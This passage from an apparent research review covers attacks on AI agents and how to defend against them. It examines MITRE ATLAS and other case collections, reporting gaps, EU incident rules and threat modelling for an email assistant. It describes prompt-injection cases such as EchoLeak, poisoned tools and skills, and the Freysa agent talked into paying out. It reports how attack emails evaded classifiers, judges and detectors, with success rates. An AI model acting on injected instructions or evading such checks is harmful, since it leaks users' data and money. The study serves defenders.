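Steps that share a label may not form a useful chokepoint, as changes to an agent's configuration show. depthfirst's researcher turned off requests for approval, and HiddenLayer's program added to the agent's standing instructions. An analyst could reasonably label both as configuration changes, and the two paths would meet in the graph. But a separate login for the safety settings would have hindered only depthfirst's attack, and write protection on the instruction file would have hindered only HiddenLayer's.

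A better test is whether one control would interrupt the attack in each case. For example, in both O'Reilly's poisoned skill and HiddenLayer's attack, an agent contacted the researchers' server. A rule that let agents contact only approved servers would probably have stopped both, even though they began in different places. The rule would not have stopped O'Reilly from reading credentials through an exposed control page. This test gives a defender a control and a list of the attacks it would and wouldn't stop, which is more specific than knowing that a technique is used often.

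### Whether more cases would solve the problem

Analysts of conventional cyberattacks have far more reports to work with. Rahman and colleagues trained a program on 94 reports in which they had marked the attackers' actions and their order. They then ran it on 713 reports and found 124 recurring pairs of techniques. The most common kind of pattern involved tricking someone into running malicious code, and the next most common involved evading anti-malware software. The researchers used only reports that described an attack step by step, so the results leave out attacks that no one documented that way.

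Longer sequences are harder to find. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) examined the campaigns in ATT&CK's public data. Only 43% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in any campaign. The data didn't give the order of the steps, so the researchers arranged each campaign's techniques by tactic, from Reconnaissance to Impact. This should make the campaigns look more alike than they were, but the researchers still found no common sequence they could reuse.

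The two results are compatible, because a pair of steps can recur in many attacks that otherwise have little in common. The second result also shows that a list of techniques leaves out much of how an attack works. To build a working imitation of the ShadowRay campaign, Ferraz and colleagues had to supply the order of the steps and the conditions each one required.

Some methods take the order of an attack's steps from the report itself. *TPPR* (2025) describes a system that searches reports for technique numbers, turns them into sequences and merges the sequences into a tree. If the sequences follow the order of the text, they can put a theft before the break-in, because many reports open with the damage and then explain how the attacker got in.

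A larger collection also makes it more important to decide what counts as one attack. Truong-Le and colleagues found 284 distinct attacks on AI agents in their 98 sources. They combined attacks that worked in the same way, even if one used an email and another a web page, so that ten demonstrations of the same trick would count as one attack. These decisions were difficult. Before two coders settled their differences, they had listed 367 attacks between them, and only 164 were on both lists.

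They then paired where attackers inserted malicious content with what later activated it, and counted the attacks in each pair. The most common pair, with 33 attacks, was content in a tool's description that took effect when the agent chose or used the tool. In another 28, outside content took effect as soon as the agent processed it. Testers can use these pairs, for example by planting content in a tool's description and checking what happens when the agent selects that tool.

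In the same data, all 18 attacks in the multi-agent class spread from one agent to another, and all 19 in the backdoor class waited for a trigger. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that both results partly reflect how they defined the classes. They also warn that their counts describe the literature, not how common the attacks are in practice.

### Tools that draw the graph

Software now makes graphs like MITRE's much easier to produce. Cunningham and Robbins (2026), in *Attack Flow*, announce a version of MITRE's graph editor that supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. Besides actions, the editor's graphs contain conditions and logical operators, so an analyst can record that the Azure team needed both the misleading inputs and access to the interface.

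An analyst who merges such graphs still has to track what kind of evidence each one contains. Ivy Oeltjenbruns's Attack Flow file for the HiddenLayer attack gives its scope as "incident", although researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration. In this format, the scope describes how much activity a graph covers, not whether the attack was real. ATLAS uses "incident" for real attacks, so someone who read the scope that way would count this exercise as one.

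The new editor can also draft a graph from a written report and suggest steps the report may have left out. A model trained on threat reports and detection data proposes techniques that often occur with those already in the graph. These suggestions can help an investigator decide where to look for more evidence. Cunningham and Robbins tell analysts to check the results against the source material.

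That check matters even more when someone later uses the graphs to count how often steps occur together. Suppose 60 of 100 reports that mention a stolen login also mention copied files. The model suggests copied files for the other 40, and analysts accept half of those suggestions without finding any evidence. The next count will show the pair in 80 of 100 cases, and a model trained on the new graphs will suggest copied files with more confidence. To prevent this, analysts can mark a suggested step as inferred and leave it out of any count until they find a source that describes it.

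## How well the collections represent real attacks

A graph of attacks can mislead if the attacks in it are unusual, even when every step has a source. Researchers carried out most of the attacks in the public collections. Attacks by criminals appear only because somebody noticed them and chose to publish them. How much this selection matters depends on what a reader wants to conclude.

### Possible, used and common

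A reader might use a collection as evidence that an attack chain is possible, that attackers use it, or that it is common.

One complete demonstration can show that an attack chain is possible, provided every step ran on a realistic system. EchoLeak meets this standard because the researchers got Copilot itself to send out data. In the poisoned container case (AML.CS0028), the model tampering took place only in a mock-up, so it doesn't meet the standard.

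Showing that attackers use a chain requires a documented case of a threat actor carrying it out, such as the ID.me fraud. According to MITRE, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The case proves that someone used the method for profit, but it doesn't show how many others did.

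Showing that a chain is common requires a rate, which is the number of attacks divided by the number of systems that attackers could have attacked in the same period. Thirteen attacks in a year would be a lot for 100 systems and very few for ten million. No public collection includes the number of systems, because contributors submit attacks, not counts of the systems they run or reports of systems that weren't attacked.

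If the number of companies watched is known, even finding no attacks can limit how common attacks are likely to be. Suppose 200 randomly chosen companies watched their AI assistants for a year, would have noticed any attack, and saw none. The true share of companies attacked would probably be below about 1.5%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no attacks among 200 companies is only about 5% (0.985²⁰⁰). Finding no matching case in ATLAS sets no such limit, because the number of companies watched is unknown.

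Proper rates can be calculated for some narrow questions. Koi checked every skill on ClawHub and found that about 12% were malicious. That rate measures how much malware attackers offered, but not how many users they harmed.

### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

The cases in MITRE's July 2026 file run from number 0 to number 67. The 52 cases from number 16 onwards consist of 13 incidents and 39 exercises:

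| Year of the attack | Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 7 |
| 2024 | 3 | 9 |
| 2025 | 6 | 15 |
| 2026 so far | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 39 |

Incidents make up a quarter of these cases and research the rest, but the split among all attacks on AI may be different. The rise from one incident in 2023 to six in 2025 is also weak evidence of a trend, partly because incidents can take years to enter the file. In September 2025, MITRE added a phishing case from December 2022, and in June 2026 it added a case from December 2024. By contrast, it added all four OpenClaw exercises within two weeks of the earliest one. More incidents from 2025 and 2026 will probably appear later.

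The incident label also covers very different events. In six of the 13, a threat actor got something of value from an AI system or its users:

- The man in the ID.me case got past an identity check.
- The ShadowRay attackers used other people's computing clusters.
- The LLMjacking group took over paid access to language models.
- A group called Storm-2139 used exposed customer credentials to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and got around its safeguards to produce sexual images of celebrities.
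- Someone published a tool that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark, waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every email to the attacker.
- Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers.

Five others failed or have no documented victim. Three are the Amazon Q code that didn't run, the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the phishing pages, which fooled one model but not the rest of the detector. The fourth is ProKYC, a tool that criminals could buy to defeat identity checks. The record describes how a buyer "could use" it but doesn't describe an actual attack. The fifth is a malware prototype containing text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse malware. The text did not work on the models researchers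 tested.

In the last two incidents, attackers used AI services as tools against ordinary computers. One group hid its commands to infected machines in traffic to OpenAI, and another had a language model write commands for its malware. A company studying how criminals attack AI systems should leave these two out.

Exercises and incidents differ most clearly in their use of prompt injection. In 21 of the 39 exercises, judging by their summaries, researchers hid instructions in something a model would read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. Only one of the 13 incidents used this method, and it was the malware prototype that didn't work. ATLAS therefore gives strong evidence that indirect prompt injection is possible, but very little that criminals profit from it. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them.

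### Who carried out the promptware cases

Brodt and colleagues describe their 36 cases as studies and real-world incidents. Their references show who carried out each one:

| Who carried it out | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Johann Rehberger | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Academic researchers | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Others | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

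The academic row includes the calendar attack on Google Assistant, which ATLAS credits to the security company SafeBreach. The last row consists of a blogger's account of instructions hidden in images, the Guardian's test of ChatGPT's search tool, and the Freysa case from November 2024.

Freysa was an open contest in which people paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions not to give it away. Anyone who persuaded the agent to pay out could keep the money, and someone won about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware, but the winner had the organisers' consent and so was not a threat actor.

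The contest is unusual because the total number of attempts is known. One of 482 succeeded, or about 0.2%. A skilled attacker should expect a different success rate, since many players were probably amateurs and later ones could learn from earlier failures.

Without Freysa, none of the 36 cases is clearly an attack by a threat actor. The closest is the Guardian's test. Brodt and colleagues write in their reference list that hidden text led to a "documented cryptocurrency theft", but their main table lists the result only as manipulated output.

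The table suggests that the cases also changed over time because security companies carried out more of them. These companies carried out one of the 12 cases in 2024, and 14 of the 21 from 2025 on. Over the same period, workplace assistants and coding tools became the most common targets. That shift may reflect attackers' growing interest in these products, but it may also reflect the interest of companies that sell protection for them.

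### What happens between an attack and a record

An attack reaches a collection only if someone detects it, someone discloses it, and a curator selects it. Each stage removes some attacks, and the losses multiply. The figures below are invented, but they show how a collection can reverse the true order of two methods:

| | Criminals using stolen logins | Researchers testing a new prompt injection |
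|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year | 10,000 | 10 |
| Share that someone detects | 10% | 100% |
| Share of those that someone discloses | 5% | 80% |
| Share of those that curators select | 2% | 50% |
| Records in the collection | 1 | 4 |

In this example stolen logins are 1,000 times as common, but the collection has four times as many records of prompt injection.

#### Detection

Unlike researchers, who always know about their own attacks, victims often don't know they have been attacked. The ShadowRay attackers had been active for at least seven months when Oligo found them, and the group that hid its commands in OpenAI traffic had been inside its victim's systems for several months. Attacks that run up a large bill or delete files are easier to notice than attacks that make a classifier wrongly accept an input, because the classifier records that input as harmless.

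Evidence of an attack on an agent can also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the text that misled the agent may exist only while the agent is working. A company that finds a strange payment a month later may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

#### Disclosure and press interest

In 2020 the founders of the ATLAS collection told contributors they must have permission to share an attack or have published it already. Researchers can usually meet this condition for their own work, but a company that has lost customer data has good reasons to keep the attack private.

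MITRE's file lists a reporter for each of the 13 incidents. Security companies or Microsoft's incident response team reported eight, and Ukraine's government cybersecurity team reported one. ID.me, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft each reported one involving their own product or service. None of the reports came from an ordinary business that had bought an AI product and discovered an attack on it.

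Bieringer and colleagues say that most other AI incident databases rely on media articles instead of reports from victims. This favours newsworthy attacks. For example, a chatbot that posts abuse gets more coverage than a fraud filter that misses slightly more fraud than it should.

#### Security companies

At least 24 of the 39 exercises came from companies that sell security products, and five more came from Rehberger. These companies have the skills and access to find serious flaws, and several of their cases led to fixes, but they also choose what to test and publish.

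A place in the ATLAS collection is good advertising for a security company, especially if its product can stop the attack. When ATLAS accepted Trend Micro's container case, the company promoted it alongside its own security platform, stressing that it was the first ATLAS case of its kind and that ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. PromptArmor, the company behind the Slack AI demonstration, has a page called *MITRE ATLAS* on its sales site, where it invites visitors to see how ATLAS "leverages PromptArmor insights".

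The findings can still be true, and a reader can check a demonstration by its steps and the product maker's response, whoever carried it out. But the number of demonstrations of a method partly reflects how many companies sell a defence against it.

#### The curators' choices

ATLAS's curators look for cases that teach something new. Colter and colleagues describe the cases added in 2024 as "designed to inform organizations about the latest threats". Curators have little reason to add a tenth fraud by the same method, because it would teach readers little about how the method works, but anyone estimating how common the method is would need all ten.

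The partners also influence which subjects the cases cover. The 16 organisations in MITRE's recent project included five banks and at least four security companies, but no small businesses. Cunningham and Dotter list wider coverage of agents and language models among the project's achievements, so the many recent cases about agents partly reflect a decision to look for them.

### Why collections should include demonstrations

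If ATLAS removed its exercises, the remaining cases would better show what criminals have done. But defenders would learn about some flaws only after an attack. Microsoft's researchers found that text on the code-sharing site GitHub could make Anthropic's Claude Code reveal a secret key. They told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May. Microsoft had also fixed EchoLeak before anyone was known to have used it.

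A demonstration can also change a product that isn't faulty in the usual sense. Researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in files that configure coding assistants. GitHub then began warning users about hidden characters. The maker of Cursor, one of the affected assistants, considered the risk the user's responsibility.

Exercises also tend to be better documented than real attacks. Researchers know what they tried, in what order, and which obstacle each step overcame, while investigators of a real attack see only the traces that remain. This makes EchoLeak more useful than most of the incidents for studying how one step makes the next possible.

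Some exercises also measure how real people behave. According to MITRE, O'Reilly recorded 16 users downloading and running his poisoned skill in its first eight hours. That is a small number, but it shows that strangers would install and run such a skill.

Demonstrations can misrepresent real attacks because attackers may choose an easier method. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that someone could make an agent hand over passwords by hiding instructions in the description of an outside tool. Five months later, in the Postmark case, a criminal used an outside tool to steal from agents' users, but did it by adding a hidden recipient to each email, without trying to fool a language model. Invariant Labs had identified the danger of tools written by strangers, but not the method the criminal used. A company that responded to the demonstration by checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions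 would have missed the Postmark attack, while one that reviewed the code of new versions might have caught it.

Demonstrations may also assume access that an attacker would have to obtain first. Researchers at Lumia Security took login tokens from the memory of desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Anthropic closed their report because the attacker would already have to be on the victim's computer, and Microsoft replied that the attack crossed no security boundary. The chain is possible, but someone who can read the computer's memory can probably do a lot of damage in other ways.

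### What other evidence shows

#### Logs from a working detector

The phishing case in ATLAS comes from the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which argued that real attackers use simple methods. The study avoids several of the filters above because it started from a commercial detector's logs, not from published attacks. The researchers checked only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, and found that 100 of them (2.2%) had been altered.

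According to MITRE's record, the attackers most often changed these pages by altering the style of the company's name (25 uses), blurring its logo (23) or cropping it (20). The record lists 147 uses of 11 methods in total, so some pages combined more than one. A person could make all of these changes by hand in an image editor.

This is strong evidence about what attackers did to one detector. But the sample contains no pages that the detector confidently accepted, which is where the most successful attacks would be, so 2.2% is not the share of all phishing pages that attackers altered to fool the detector.

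#### Reports from practitioners

Grosse and colleagues' survey of 271 practitioners does allow rates to be calculated, but the results described earlier concern what outsiders could reach, not how often they attacked. The group also assembled a separate collection of 32 incidents, whose source Bieringer and colleagues classify as anonymous reports. Such reports can reveal attacks that a company would never announce, but outsiders can't check them.

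The 32 incidents combine earlier reports with newly collected ones, so they don't all come from the 271 practitioners surveyed. Dividing 32 by 271 gives 12%, but this isn't the share of practitioners who had experienced an attack.

#### An argument from costs

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that attacks on models are unlikely in most businesses. Training a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool, can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. The paper concludes that most companies should keep the more accurate model and reduce the risk in other ways.

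They support this with a simple model of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on normal inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, and training costs are left out, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is:

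z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The researchers admit that an attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A customer who receives a loan in error may repay it, for example, but a criminal will move the money abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as a mistake, their equation gives:

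z = A × k × p / (1 − p + k × p)

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with a mistake | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 10 times | 0.09 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |

The share of accuracy worth giving up for robustness ranges from almost none to nearly half, depending on how often attacks happen and what they cost. A company may be able to estimate the cost, but it can't get the frequency from the public collections. The researchers therefore have a good argument for comparing costs before making a model more robust, but they haven't measured how improbable attacks are.

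#### Whether these findings hold for agents

The claim that attackers prefer simple methods has held up well since 2025. The Postmark attacker added a recipient to emails, the AIXBT thief broke into a control dashboard, and most of the malicious skills on ClawHub delivered ordinary malware. None of these attackers is known to have calculated changes to an input to fool a model. Pustozerova and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2026 review, which names phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks as attackers' preferred methods.

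They go further and describe more sophisticated attacks as having "low prevalence", based partly on how few incidents anyone has documented. Because many attacks go undetected or undisclosed, a small number of records is weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

The argument that attacks are unlikely in most businesses seems weaker for agents. The three researchers consider a model less likely to be a target if a company uses it internally rather than with customers. Copilot is an internal assistant, but EchoLeak worked because Copilot also read email from strangers. An attacker can write instructions in plain English and send them to thousands of companies at almost no cost, without knowing which model any of them uses.

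Attackers also have more reason to copy valuable models than to copy those of most businesses. The companies behind the campaigns that Anthropic reported spread millions of queries over thousands of accounts, an average of about 670 per account, so no single account had to make very many.

The researchers' practical advice has held up better than their estimate of the risk. They recommend changing the system around a model before trying to make the model harder to fool. OpenClaw's developers did this when they made its control page require confirmation before connecting to a new server.

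### Proposals for better reports

#### A standard form for incidents

The scheme that ETSI chose as the basis for its standard began with calls to 12 experts in mid-2024. Bieringer and colleagues asked them what they would want from an incident report, then compared their answers with existing databases and research. In early 2026 they were collecting feedback from another 20 experts to adapt the scheme to agents.

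The scheme's questions cover the exact model, its intended use, and where in the supply chain the weakness came from. If a company reports a malicious component, others that use it could then receive a warning. Reporters can stay anonymous, which may encourage companies to come forward. Reporters can also skip questions, so embarrassing details may still be missing.

A common form for reporting incidents would make them easier to compare and reduce the need to guess at missing steps. It wouldn't help with attacks that nobody notices, and it wouldn't show how common detected attacks are relative to the number of AI systems in use. To measure that, a fixed group of companies would need to report every month how many AI systems they run and how many attacks they found, even when they found none.

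#### Logs that show what an agent did

A form is only useful if the company has the facts to fill it in. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to propose 17 kinds of information that companies should record about agents.

Suppose the firm in the invoice example finds that its assistant has sent suppliers' bank details to a stranger. Several of the proposed records would help it reconstruct the attack:

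| What the firm needs to know | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Where the instruction came from | The source and version of all outside data |
| Whether the assistant stored it for later | Everything the assistant read from and wrote to memory |
| How the details left the firm | Each tool used, what the assistant sent to it, and what came back |
| Whose permissions the assistant used | Its identity, and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task |
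| Whether a person could have stopped it | How much the assistant could do alone, and how much it did alone |

The proposal separates what an agent could do from what it did. An assistant may have access to 20 tools and use two of them in an attack. The firm could assess its exposure from a list of all 20, but it would need a log of the two to see how the attack worked. With such logs, a curator could mark more steps as observed rather than inferred.

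Detailed logs also create risks. They may contain customers' personal data, passwords and trade secrets. A hijacked agent might alter its own log, so the company would have to store it where the agent can't change it. An attacker could cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should keep and what it should publish. They haven't yet tested whether companies can collect these records at a reasonable cost.

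### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents to regulators. The main dates, most of which Pustozerova and colleagues set out, are:

| Date | Who it affects | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents under Article 73, usually to a national authority |
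| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | The main requirements for high-risk systems, including logs |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same requirements |

An EU package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the last two dates. As a result, the duty to report under Article 73 starts before the duty to keep logs. The postponed part of the law also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 requires in practice before December 2027.

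When the logging rules apply, companies will have to keep logs for at least six months. The law doesn't explicitly require these logs to cover an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it passes to other agents. Six months may also be too short. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory in January and the instruction takes effect in August, the company may already have deleted the record of how it got there.

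A more basic limit is that Article 73 defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The incident must lead to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. If an attacker takes control of a high-risk system and the provider stops the attack before any of these happens, Article 73 doesn't require a report.

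Such a rule can miss attacks like the one on Amazon Q, which failed only because of a syntax error. The attack caused no harm, so it would not have triggered the duty even if the law had treated the assistant as high-risk. But other companies could have learned as much from it as if the code had worked, because the attacker had completed every step except the last. Other laws may fill part of this gap, such as the EU's data protection rules if personal data leaks.

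Bieringer and colleagues also include harm in their definition of an AI security incident. Their scheme could still record the weakness behind a harmless attack, but as a vulnerability rather than an incident. A researcher who used only the incident reports would therefore miss attacks that defenders stopped before they caused harm, and would have trouble learning which defences work.

It makes sense to legally require reports only of serious harm, because regulators couldn't examine every suspicious email that an assistant ignored, and companies might stop looking for attacks if each discovery created legal work. EU aviation law deals with a similar problem by combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones. It requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, which could gather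 reports of near misses like the Amazon Q attack without making each one a legal matter.

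## Using cases to build threat models, tests and exercises

A company can learn from the record of an attack without knowing how common the attack is. It can check which of the documented steps would work on its own system and defend against those. This produces a threat model, which for a working system is a list of the ways someone could attack it and what each way requires. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using ATLAS to support this work, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

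The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the system.
2. Choose cases in which the target had a similar design, whether or not they are famous.
3. Strike out the steps whose preconditions the system doesn't meet.
4. For each step struck out, look for another way to get the same result.
5. Put a control or a test at each link that remains.

### A threat model for an email assistant

The accounts clerk's assistant from the earlier invoice example can serve as the system to protect. Someone at the firm should write down how it works before opening any case, because a person who starts from a case tends to look only for the weakness in that case. The description might be:

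- The assistant reads the clerk's mailbox, including mail from strangers. A filter first checks new mail for prompt injection.
- To answer a question, it retrieves the ten most relevant emails.
- It can open supplier records, which include bank details.
- It can email anyone without asking the clerk, through an add-on made by another company.
- It shows its answers as plain text, without links or images.
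- It can't browse the web, run programs or change its own instructions.

ATLAS has no field for a system's design, so the firm has to choose cases by reading the summaries. EchoLeak fits well because Copilot also combined strangers' email with internal files. The Postmark theft fits because the firm also depends on an outside tool to send email. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw went further than either, but most steps in its chain require an agent that can run commands and edit its own instructions.

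The firm can now go through EchoLeak's steps:

| Step in EchoLeak | Does the firm's assistant meet the precondition? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Get an email past the prompt-injection filter | Yes, it has a similar filter | Keep |
| Have the assistant retrieve the email | Yes, it searches stored mail | Keep |
| Have it pick out valuable data | Yes, it can open supplier records | Keep |
| Put the data in a link | No, answers contain no links | Strike out |
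| Have an image load automatically | No, answers contain no images | Strike out |
| Go through an approved Teams service | No, nothing loads from outside | Strike out |

The last three steps served only to send the data out, and the firm's assistant can do that by emailing it to the attacker, which makes the chain shorter than the original. If the firm stopped before looking for this substitute, it would wrongly conclude that nobody could get data out.

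The attacker may be able to succeed without getting any data out. An email could make the assistant tell the clerk that a supplier has changed banks, and the clerk might then pay the attacker. This attack needs neither supplier records nor an outgoing message, so controls on them would not affect it.

In a third route, modelled on the Postmark theft, an update to the email add-on makes it copy every outgoing message. The filter on incoming mail does not stop this.

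### What to measure at each link

The firm can draw the surviving steps as a dependency graph, then decide how to test each link. The tester should use invented supplier records and an outside address they control.

| Link | What the tester measures | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes the filter | Share of test emails that pass, and share of ordinary mail wrongly blocked | A second filter that works differently |
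| The assistant retrieves it | Share of the clerk's usual questions that bring it up | Keep strangers' mail separate from supplier records |
| The assistant looks up bank details | Share of those answers with a lookup that the clerk didn't request | Open only the records of suppliers the clerk names |
| The assistant emails them out | Share of those lookups after which the correct details reach the tester | Allow only approved addresses |
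| The clerk believes a false change of bank | Share of false claims that appear in answers, and whether the clerk checks them | Phone the supplier on a number already on file |
| An update copies outgoing mail | Whether the recipients in the mail server's log match those the assistant chose | Test each new version before installing it |

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, made similar measurements on a large scale. They ran a public competition against a simulated email assistant, in which 839 people registered to write emails that would make it send an unauthorised message. The participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each attempt had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers. The first phase gave these results:

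| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | – |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of submissions to the competition completed the chain. The firm can't adopt the competition's percentages, partly because the organisers guaranteed retrieval in two of the four difficulty levels, whereas a stranger's email to the clerk would have to be retrieved from among years of real mail. One of the competition's two models, GPT-4o-mini, was hardest to attack when the assistant had only two emails to summarise, so a tester who used a nearly empty mailbox might conclude that the assistant is safer than it is.

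Even if few emails succeed, a large share of attackers may get at least one through. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as a judge needed 506. An attacker with an automatic tool could send either number of emails, so the firm should also measure whether anyone would notice hundreds of failed attempts.

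### Calculating the chance that a chain succeeds

Suppose that the firm's tests cover emails that have already passed the filter. The assistant retrieves 90% of them. In half of those cases it looks up the bank details, and in 60% of those it sends the details out. Each figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is their product:

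0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, or 27%

The firm then allows the assistant to email only approved addresses, which stops nine in ten of the outgoing messages. The last step's probability of success falls from 0.6 to 0.06, so the whole chain succeeds 2.7% of the time.

However, an attacker who has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox could have the details sent there. If this works in 30% of cases where the direct route fails, the chance of getting the details out is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.342. The chain then succeeds 15.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.342). The control has removed less than half of the risk, although testing only the direct route would suggest a 90% reduction.

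Treating related steps as independent can cause an equally large error. Of 100 test emails, the assistant retrieves 90, looks up the details for 45 and sends them out for 27. An email that persuades the model to do the lookup is also more likely to persuade it to send the result. A tester who overlooked this link might divide the 27 by all 90 retrieved emails, get 0.3 for the last step, and calculate 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5%, which is half the true figure of 27%.

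In the competition, the same mistake would have overstated the risk. About half of the retrieved emails escaped detection, and 11.3% of all retrieved emails led to a tool call. Multiplying these rates gives 5.6%, but only 2.0% of retrieved emails both escaped detection and led to a call. The assistant called the email tool for 19% of the detected emails (34,000 of 183,000) but only 4% of the undetected ones, which Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between hiding an instruction and getting the model to follow it.

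Defences can also fail together. TaskTracker is a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed the model's task. Two versions of it missed 23.9% and 11.9% of the attacks. If their failures were unrelated, 2.8% of the attacks would have got past both, but 7.3% did, because many of the same emails were hard for both to detect. The firm would probably gain more from two different kinds of filter than from two versions of one.

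The firm has to get the inputs to such a calculation from tests of its own system, because case collections rarely record how many attempts failed. Estimating each step by judgement is also risky. For one type of network attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives step-by-step probabilities that multiply to 0.084, while separate evidence about the whole chain gives 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper doesn't explain the difference or use the lower figure in its totals.

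### Emulation tools and tabletop exercises

In an emulation, testers carry out a known attack's steps against their own system to see which steps their defences stop. In its project with partner organisations, MITRE also developed guidance and structures for playbooks that set out these steps. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The scenarios' code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically, and testers can choose which model to attack.

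In May 2026, MITRE still planned to release this code publicly and to add it to Caldera, its software for automating emulations. Cunningham and Dotter report no results on whether the playbooks help a company detect or stop more attacks.

A tabletop exercise tests people instead of software. Participants are given an invented incident and discuss what they would do. In 2024 CISA ran the US government's first such exercise with industry on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and, according to CISA, involved more than 50 experts from organisations including Microsoft, OpenAI, the FBI and the National Security Agency. They practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system.

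The exercise contributed to a playbook for cooperation between government and companies. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's accounts give the aims and participants, but don't report how quickly anyone responded or whether the second group did better than the first. The scenario from the first exercise is public, so the firm could adapt it. Running it would show the firm things that no test of the model would, such as who has the authority to switch off the assistant on a Friday evening.

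The firm could also start from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), which has sample playbooks for poisoned training data and for prompt injection through several channels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the work that would improve AI security most for its cost. Standards for red-teaming came second and incident response playbooks third, which suggests that these experts don't consider the existing ones sufficient. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

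The email competition provides the best measurements of whether defences reduce successful attacks. Among teams that tried the level where they had to steal a figure from another email, 60% beat GPT-4o-mini when a text classifier protected it, 32% when the judge did, and 17% when all the defences were combined. After the organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, nobody beat the full combination on that model. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change helped. These results support combining defences on a simulated assistant, but they don't show that companies suffer fewer attacks if they run emulations or tabletop exercises.

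### How tests based on cases go wrong

A common mistake is to test only the recorded procedure. If the firm replayed EchoLeak exactly, its assistant would pass because it can't load an image, but the tester would miss that data could still leave by email. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes how to check for this in conventional security by listing the distinct ways to carry out a technique and counting how many the defences detect. Detecting two of eight ways, for example, gives a coverage of 2/8. The firm could make a similar list of ways to get data out of its assistant, starting with a new address, a hijacked supplier's mailbox and a hidden extra recipient.

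Fixed sets of test attacks have the same weakness. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier test sets, which mostly use a few templates. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their participants' emails, the model made the unauthorised tool call 32% of the time.

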